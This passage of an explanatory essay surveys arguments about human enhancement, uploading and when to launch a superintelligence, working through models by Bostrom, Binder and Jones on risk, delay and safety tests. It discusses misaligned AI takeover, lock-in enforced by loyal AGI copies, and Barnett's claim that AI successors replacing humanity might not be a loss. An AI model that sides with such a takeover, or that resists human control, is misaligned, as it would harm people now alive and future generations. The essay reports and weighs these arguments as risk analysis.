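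The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* questions Agar's predictions, objecting that brilliant descendants who found our problems boring could find harder ones, and that much of Agar's psychology is guesswork. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar, at least about values. Bronstein observes that humans share some kinds of relationship with chimpanzees, but few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. Neither side has direct evidence, since nobody has undergone the change.

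### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) argues the opposite. It defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities it considers are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Bostrom claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. The second claim does not follow from the first. Joe Bloggs, Bostrom's example of an ordinary man, might agree that the composer Haydn had a better life than his own. But if becoming Haydn wiped out Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, Bloggs might no longer exist to benefit.

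In support of the first claim, Bostrom tells of a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe could reasonably suppose, before exploring it, that such a large and varied territory contains something of great value. Similarly, he argues, posthumans could live a far wider range of lives than humans can, and it would be surprising if the human range already included all the best ones. The story gives people a reason to explore, but a larger territory probably has more dangers too. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible.

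He also argues that people are poor judges of lives they have not tried. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and not smoking. If answers about an ordinary long life are this inconsistent, a reader's first reaction to the two futures at the start of this section may also be unreliable.

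The pod people, however, would also recommend their way of life, even though they can't see what was good about love. Someone who becomes paraplegic still cares about most of the things they cared about before, and can compare the two lives. Testimony from people who have changed is good evidence when they can still appreciate what they lost, and much weaker evidence when the change has removed that ability.

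Bostrom writes that the case for someone remaining the same person as their mind is enhanced is strongest if the changes come gradually, the person freely chooses each step, and old abilities remain usable alongside the new ones. The person should also keep their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and the change should fit the story they tell about their life. Bostrom sees no reason why a greater mind should lose its old pleasures, since people who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs.

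Bostrom compares becoming posthuman with growing up. Adults have far greater abilities than infants and very different interests, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. Children also cannot understand romantic love or why adults care so much about it, and people today may be in the same position with regard to posthuman emotions. The comparison answers the objection that large changes are always bad for the person who changes. It gives less support to the claim that becoming posthuman would be good, because every adult has been a child and can say how growing up turned out, while nobody can yet say this about becoming posthuman. Bostrom also sets aside risks and social effects, and assumes a society that suits its posthuman members. He set out to show only that becoming posthuman could be good for people, and his argument supports that conclusion.

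### Choosing a life that nobody can yet imagine

Paul doubts that people can make such choices in the usual way. She asks her readers to imagine that Dracula offers them a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love it, but that nobody can know what it's like without becoming one. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could only learn by having it and changes what they most care about. Her real-life example is having a first child.

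To compare two lives by what living them would be like, a person must know what each would be like. When a choice is transformative, they know this about only one of the lives, and they don't know what they will value afterwards. Becoming posthuman would meet both parts of Paul's definition if any choice does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys several replies from philosophers. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys the experience, but no one can describe it. Looking seems rational, which suggests that people can know an experience will be good without knowing what it is like. Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should estimate how their preferences might change and how likely each change is, then choose what is best for their past, present and future selves taken together. Paul objects that this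 treats a person's future self like a stranger.

The mystery box is a good reply to Paul for many ordinary decisions, but it depends on reports from people who have looked inside. The first people to enhance themselves radically would have no such reports, and those who came later would have to decide whether the first were more like contented parents or pod people. Small, reversible steps would help with both problems, because each step would produce witnesses who still remembered and valued ordinary life.

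Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, meaning the discovery of what the new life is like and who they will become. This is a reasonable basis for an individual's choice, but a poor one for a decision that would take everybody into an incomprehensible future, because many people do not want to make that discovery.

### Four places for humans after a singularity

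Chalmers thinks there are four options for humans in a world with more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He considers extinction obviously undesirable from a self-interested point of view. In isolation, people and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world of its own. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this, since they would be shutting themselves off from progress elsewhere. Isolation could keep everyday life comprehensible, but people would not know what was happening outside or whether it threatened them.

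Inferiority means sharing a world with the machines as lesser beings, as people do in the second of the two futures. Chalmers suspects this may be unworkable because the machines would operate so much faster than people, and he thinks it would make human lives much less significant. Even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, he would much prefer to be their peer.

That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers expects that people would eventually have to give up the biological brain entirely to match the machines' speed and capacity. In one method of uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In another, tiny devices would learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time until no biological neurons remained. Either way, any gain in understanding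 would have to come from enhancing the copy afterwards.

Integration lets people keep understanding the world only if they survive the process. For uploading, Chalmers divides the question of survival into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers is fairly optimistic that a silicon system could be conscious. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers favours functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either, and he sees no relevant difference between the two. If artificial neurons replaced a person's own and each did exactly what the old one did, the person would go on behaving as before. But no instrument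 detects consciousness, so this behaviour would not show whether the person was still conscious.

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that this doubt is enough to make uploading irrational. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's example of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rule book. Searle says that neither the man nor the room understands a word, and that the same is true of computers. If Searle is right, uploading would replace a person who could not follow events with a machine that would answer every question about the superintelligent world correctly but understand nothing.

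Agar treats uploading as a bet. Let p be the probability that uploads are not conscious, G the extra value of a successful upload compared with staying biological, and L the value of the life that a failed upload would destroy. Uploading has the higher expected value only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Agar thinks a 20% chance of failure, or even less, is enough to rule it out. At 20%, G must be more than a quarter of L. He expects L to be enormous, because medicine may by then let people live for a thousand years in their own bodies. Enthusiasts such as Kurzweil would say G is enormous too. If Paul is right, nobody can settle this in advance, since G is the value of a life nobody has yet experienced. The bet also looks much better to someone who is dying anyway and so has little to lose.

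Even a conscious upload might not be the same person in the sense that matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Someone whose mind had grown a thousandfold might have changed at least as much. Bostrom's conditions are the best available protection, but they require change to be gradual. If machines improved much faster than people could safely change, people would have to abandon those conditions or fall behind.

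Some people would stay behind in any case. Agar expects rational people to replace peripheral parts of their brains, such as those that process vision, but to stop before the parts they consider essential to conscious experience. Others would have no choice. Bronstein points out that the world's poor already lack treatment for easily remedied diseases such as malaria, and would have no access to enhancement. Both groups would live as inferiors to those who integrated, which Chalmers hoped nobody would have to do. They could still follow some of what was happening if enhanced friends and relatives explained it to them, as adults explain the world to children. But the enhanced would have to go on caring about the people they had left behind, and Agar doubts they would.

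## How strong is the case for delay if future generations count?

On an impersonal view, the case for delay depends largely on how many people could live in the far future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this number by asking what humanity loses for every moment it has not settled the stars.

Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. Earlier writers had suggested that a very advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² calculations a second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ a second or fewer. On those figures, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated human lives at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay prevents about 10²⁹ of them. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gave a lower figure of more than ten trillion lives prevented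 per second, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star.

Bostrom took this as an argument for putting safety ahead of speed. A delay loses only the lives that would have been lived during it, whereas extinction loses all future lives. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lose the same amount on average. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

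The argument works for anyone who thinks that the value of good lives adds up, and that a life matters as much in the distant future as it does now. It works whether pleasure, friendship or noble character makes a life good. It does not work for someone who counts only existing people, and Bostrom's 2026 models of that case support much less waiting.

The ten million years is not a recommended delay, because waiting has its own risks. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year while it waits, ten years of waiting cancel the gain of one percentage point. On the impersonal view, almost all the harm from delay comes from this background risk.

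### Binder's model of when to launch

A simple model by Binder compares the background risk of extinction with the risk of launching a superintelligence. Humanity has a yearly chance h of going extinct until it launches one, which it can do at any time. The launch carries a one-off risk r that the machine is misaligned and everybody dies. If the machine is aligned, humanity is safe for good and achieves its full potential. The only aim is to make that outcome as likely as possible, so the model ignores how soon it comes and how pleasant life is beforehand.

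With a background hazard of h a year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). The chance of a good outcome from launching in year t is therefore e^(−ht) × (1 − r), where r is the launch risk at that time. If safety work reduces r at a continuous rate k, waiting lowers the launch risk by kr a year. But waiting also loses h(1 − r) a year, the background hazard multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. Waiting is better while the gain is larger than the loss, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal, at r = h/(k + h).

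Suppose the risk at launch starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The formula gives 0.001/0.101, so people should launch when the risk reaches about 1%, after about 39 years. Their chance of a good outcome is then 95%, compared with 50% if they launch at once. The table shows the results for other invented values.

| Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
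|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 118 years | 85% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 20 years | 54% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none | 50% |

A higher background hazard always shortens the wait. Slower safety work can lengthen it, because the risk takes longer to fall to an acceptable level, but each year of waiting then does less good. In the fourth row, people wait twenty years to improve their chances by four percentage points. In the last row, safety work reduces the risk only enough to offset the background hazard, so waiting gains nothing.

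The exact launch date matters much less than the formula implies. In the first example, ten years of delay raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 81%, and twenty years raise it to 91%. After that the curve is almost flat, reaching about 94% after 30 years and 95% after 60. If safety work progresses that fast, the model strongly supports the first decade of delay but only weakly supports the fourth.

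The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the level of risk they should finally accept. Someone who thinks the risk today is 10% rather than 50% should still wait until it falls to 1%, which would take 23 years.

Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, its own interest favors launching the AI once the risk from doing so falls to 9%, although humanity would do better if it waited until the risk fell to 1%. Sharing safety techniques could therefore backfire, because a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would give such a government a reason to launch immediately.

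### How much of the danger would superintelligence remove?

The model should count the background hazard only to the extent that superintelligence would remove it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine a world in which the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. People there must pass through dangerous levels of technology to reach a safe one, and faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level, so slowing down makes long-term survival less likely. But this reasoning does not cover danger from the launch itself, because building an untested machine sooner does not make it safer.

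The charity evaluator GiveWell tried to weigh the two kinds of danger using survey answers from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. It found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, but that this result was highly sensitive to numbers that are very hard to estimate. Binder's formula has the same weakness, because a tenfold error in estimating the background hazard changes the acceptable launch risk roughly ninefold.

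Thorstad, who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, also doubts that reducing existential risk is as valuable as Bostrom thinks. According to *High Risk, Low Reward*, a summary of his argument, preventing a catastrophe now has overwhelming value only if later risks become very small, because otherwise another catastrophe will probably follow. With a risk of 0.1% a year for ever, civilisation could expect to last about a thousand years, a millionth of the billion years that Bostrom's argument depends on.

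Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, instead expect AI to produce a century's worth of new technology, including new weapons, in under a decade. They think this would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. If they are right, reaching superintelligence would not quickly end the danger, and there is less reason to hurry. Thorstad's argument makes the whole question less important, but it doesn't give a reason to hurry.

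### Barnett's objection: would AI successors be worth less?

In Binder's model, a takeover by misaligned AI is as bad as an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves nothing behind. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this is a mistake common to most arguments for delay. Machines that killed or overpowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. They might settle the galaxy, and their lives might be worth living. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally, whatever they are made of, can't assume that such a future has no value. Barnett concludes that the standard case for delay depends on an undefended preference for the human species.

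Barnett accepts that somebody could defend it by showing that AIs would have no consciousness, would suffer terribly, or would care less than humans do about creating good lives. But he thinks advocates of delay have rarely tried, and he doubts that the evidence would support them. Octopuses seem to be conscious although their brains evolved almost entirely separately from ours, which suggests that consciousness arises readily in intelligent creatures. And few humans are utilitarians, so AIs would not have to do very well by utilitarian standards to match them. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he concluded that alignment work was plausibly about neutral for someone who wants the greatest possible total welfare, and much easier to justify as a way of protecting people now alive.

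MacAskill accepts part of this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay that favours caution. He agrees that calling an AI takeover bad in the long run requires judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He extends the point to ordinary extinction, and thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. Given guesses like these, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first seems.

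The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes Barnett's view of where value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from beings who set out to create good lives, and very little from the experiences of AIs that happen to be doing economic work. If so, how good the future is depends mainly on the values that the people or machines in charge would hold after long reflection. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to move towards views he would share, and expects current training to give AIs odd and very specific values. Barnett replies that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI happy. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings would create far fewer new minds.

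Another participant in that exchange offered a toy calculation with a million possible sets of values, of which existing humans hold a thousand, including yours. If humans stay in charge and each of those thousand sets has equal influence, yours gets a thousandth of the resources. If an AI picks its values at random from the million, your set's expected share is a millionth. The calculation shows why anyone should be reluctant to gamble with their values. Barnett objects that AIs learn from human writing, so they don't pick their values at random. He adds that human values also change with each generation, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Both are fair points, though future humans will still have more in common with present humans than an AI is likely to.

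A better reply holds whichever civilisation is superior. As long as people keep control, they can always create AIs with the values they want later, as Greenblatt notes, but they cannot take control back once they lose it. Someone who shares Barnett's doubts should therefore want humanity to choose and design a successor carefully, rather than accept whichever AI seizes power first. Barnett answers that delay could also do harm here, by entrenching human values that are worse than the ones AIs would have had. That could happen, but only if people kept control and then failed to use it to create AIs with better values.

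Barnett's objection also needs a stronger claim than it first appears to, because it removes the reason to wait only if an AI civilisation would be worth nearly as much as a good human-led one. In the first illustration, suppose it would be worth half as much, while extinction from other causes would still be a total loss. The best wait then falls only from 39 years to 32. At nine-tenths as much, the best wait is 16 years, and the reason to wait disappears only at about 98%. Barnett thinks AIs might be worth more than humans, so he could accept even that figure as an average. But he would then be relying on his own estimate, with no better evidence than the people he criticises.

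### How haste or delay could lock in bad values

Barnett's worry about entrenching human values concerns lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes fixed for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in from a certain moment if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

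Forethought's essay describes how this could work. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It gives the AGI command of an automated police force and army, and stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, the regime reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant. Past regimes lost power because rulers died, soldiers changed sides and children disagreed with their parents, but a regime staffed by copies of one loyal AGI need not face any of these problems.

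Haste makes this more likely, because in a fast intelligence explosion a small lead can turn into overwhelming power before anyone reacts. Even temporary power could become permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who can count on ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their values might be whatever they happened to believe in the year they won, before anyone had time to debate those beliefs.

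A long delay could also lead to the same outcome. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett considers a pause with no fixed end date, and notes that MacAskill once suggested that humanity might reflect for "a million years" before taking irreversible steps. Barnett fears that pushing the world towards such a pause raises the risk of global totalitarianism. Some authority would have to enforce the pause everywhere, and it could use that power to prolong its own rule.

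How dangerous this is depends on what AI can do when the pause begins. A tyrant without advanced AI still grows old and needs officials and soldiers who may desert. But a ban on new systems would not remove existing ones, and governments already use AI for video surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could use AI of only intermediate ability to seize a country, long before superintelligence exists. A pause would be most dangerous if it began when machines could already replace police and soldiers but people had not yet agreed on who may command them.

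One safeguard is to make every major commitment expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, signed interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A pause that lapsed unless renewed would be less likely to become permanent by default, though an expiry date is little protection against a government that can ignore its own laws.

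### Which decisions can wait for AI's help

People might hope to avoid these difficulties by building an aligned superintelligence first and asking it to solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, today's searches for new drugs achieve little beyond the next few years. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology, and on technology that changes people's preferences, until later.

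Other problems arise before a superintelligence can help. If a small group uses AI to take over a government, nobody can later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, since the group will control it. Some processes may also take years even with a superintelligence's help, such as negotiating treaties or waiting for politicians and company heads to leave their posts.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to sign. The United States and China, for example, could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources afterwards to a 20% chance of all of them.

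In a few cases, MacAskill and Moorhouse want to postpone the decision itself. They suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, because whoever arrives first might hold them for ever. People could then use superintelligent advice to decide how to divide the systems.

Extra years before superintelligence are therefore most valuable if people spend them on decisions that cannot wait. The speed of the transition also matters, but Binder's model omits it by treating the launch as a single moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite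 different and much riskier.

They suggest giving people more time by slowing the intelligence explosion or, more surprisingly, by starting it earlier. If developers find some of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left to find all at once, and the fastest period will be less extreme. Governments would also have longer to use good AI advice before they face the hardest decisions. But starting earlier leaves less time for safety work before the explosion, and that is the time that matters most in Binder's model.

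## How strong is the case for delay if only people now alive count?

On a person-affecting view, human extinction would be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, and the generations who would never exist add nothing to the loss. But those eight billion people will die anyway, nearly all of them within a century, unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could bring that improvement, anyone who died during a delay to make it safer would lose centuries of life.

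In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He is partly answering Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

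Some writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people without superintelligence are not. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up over the months. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die waiting. The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity, which can outlive all its present members.

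### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a bad launch kills everyone at once, while a good one permanently lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

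Let x be the probability that the launch goes badly. Launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is therefore better if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general condition is x < 1 − q0m1/(q1m0), where m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life were also twice as good.

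The calculation compares building superintelligence only with going without it for ever, which makes the 97% threshold less reckless than it sounds. Few advocates of delay want to go without it for ever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, according to Bostrom. For most people the practical question is how long to wait.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe exponentially, so that the risk at time t is p = p0e^(−kt), where p0 is the risk today and k is the rate of progress. If the launch happens at time t, the average remaining life of people now alive is

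E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p)/m1.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1/m1 years that follow if it does.

To find the best date, consider waiting a little longer. Each extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe by about kp. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, which is a fraction m1 of the life they would have after a successful launch. The cost is that each person has a probability m0 of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − p. The gain and the cost are equal when kp + m1 = m0(1 − p). People should therefore launch when the risk has fallen to

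p = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, this is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 19% after about nine and a half years. The table shows how people now alive would fare if the wait were shorter or longer.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
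| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 866 years |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 79% | 899 years |
| 20 years | 7% | 61% | 807 years |
| 39 years | 1% | 38% | 548 years |

The last row shows the wait that Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives for the same starting risk and rate of progress when all future generations count and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. That wait would be worse for people now alive than an immediate launch at a 50% risk of extinction, but any wait of up to about 27 years would be better for them. A person-affecting view therefore supports a substantial delay in this example, though a much shorter one than an impersonal view does.

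Bostrom's appendix gives the same rule, solved for the date instead of the risk. His tables use a risk that falls by 10% a year (k = 0.105), which gives a wait of 9.4 years from a 50% starting risk. One entry in the table of waiting times seems to be a mistake. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% start, but the formula gives 31.4.

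The best wait depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. If that risk starts at 50% and halves every year, people should wait 3.9 years. If it starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting would lose more lives than it saved. If it starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years. If it stays at 99%, they should never launch, because that is above the 97% threshold.

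### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The calculation so far values a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as next year, and its result depends on people caring almost that much about their distant future. Some people care less about later years simply because they are further away, which Bostrom represents with a discount rate of 3% a year. The death rates separately account for the chance of not living that long. At that discount rate, the average life of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and the average life of 40 years as about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

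Discounting has less effect on the best launch date. The risk at which people should launch becomes (m0 − m1)/(k + m0 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. In the main example, discounting lowers this risk from 19% to about 16% and lengthens the wait from 9.5 to 11.6 years.

A better quality of life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, since every year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But with a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above about 34%, because a short wait would improve the chance of reaching that life. A large gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, so impatient people want to launch sooner to reach the better life.

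Risk aversion is a reason for more caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, even though it would leave their expected lifespan unchanged, and many would still refuse if winning also brought $10,000. Bostrom models this by raising length of life to the power 1 − γ, with γ = 0.26, so that a life 35 times as long counts as only 14 times as good. He takes that value from health economics, where researchers ask about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of a thousand years.

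The next table shows how long it is best to wait in three cases as Bostrom adds these considerations. Each row includes the considerations from the rows above it.

| Considerations included | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
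| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, as they are in the first two columns. The third column is for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and safety research is slow, as many advocates of a long ban do. That person should want to wait decades, even if they give no weight to future generations.

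### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones had already asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He found that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. His model includes people born in the future, so it isn't strictly person-affecting, but in its simplest version population size cancels out.

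In that version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They should stop using it once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. That number rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

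Economists also use γ for how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The value of a year of life then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about one in three. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should stop immediately for either value of γ. Jones admits he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

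In a second model the risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept. The "singularity" columns assume that consumption becomes infinite immediately. The columns with longer lives assume that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Singularity | Singularity, longer lives |
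|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, but a longer life is worth a much larger risk. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both are chances of dying.

This also explains most of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 25–30%. Bostrom's threshold formula, applied to Jones's death rates and 1% discount rate, gives 25% with no growth in consumption. Bostrom and Jones mostly agree about how to value longer lives, but they differ over how long those lives would be and how much their distant years should count.

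In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen lives, people who care more about the future, and so have a lower discount rate, should accept less risk. If AI does lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because many future generations would also enjoy the longer lives. The result depends partly on the birth rate staying the same, so that longer lives also make the population grow faster for ever. In another of Jones's examples, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, a society should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double its life expectancy. But that example compares populations of constant size, so it does not consider what humanity could become if it survived.

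Jones's model has no option to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Tom Houlden added one in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). He corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is best for some values of the inputs.

### Why Bostrom favours a short pause after AGI

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work later. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects fast progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers use up the easier ideas.

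In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, and the risk fell at 5% a year after those first 1.3 years, people should pause for exactly 1.3 years. The risk of killing everyone at launch would still be about 26%.

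If AGI is ten years away and people can choose how fast to develop it, the best plan when the starting risk is 50% is often to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. They give up ten years of slow safety progress to get the fast progress sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At very high starting risks, some of his examples favour no acceleration.

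The general advice to wait when waiting improves safety the most is more reliable than the exact pause lengths. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the results because Bostrom assumed that progress slows down at those points. If the windfall lasted three years, the best pauses would often last three years too. The advice to hurry beforehand also depends on the assumption that hurrying does no harm beyond the loss of research time. If a rushed project produced a more dangerous AGI than a careful one, the case for speed would be weaker.

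The death rate might also change during the pause. AI just short of AGI could make waiting more dangerous by helping people make biological weapons or start wars, while effective anti-ageing medicine would make waiting safer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would expose them to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In the example with a 50% risk, cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and halving the discount rate as well lengthens it to 14.9 years. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such medicine is without superintelligence.

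Safety tests add another reason to pause, because people can choose a launch date based on the results. In the model with tests, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and an AI with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, because it keeps failing, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

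Tests lengthen the average wait in some cases and shorten it in others. In one example, the average wait rises from 1.5 to 3 years and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the average risk rises slightly and the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow an earlier launch. The benefit is small, at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes weak and infrequent tests. Any benefit requires the people in charge to act on a bad result.

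### Who gains from an earlier launch

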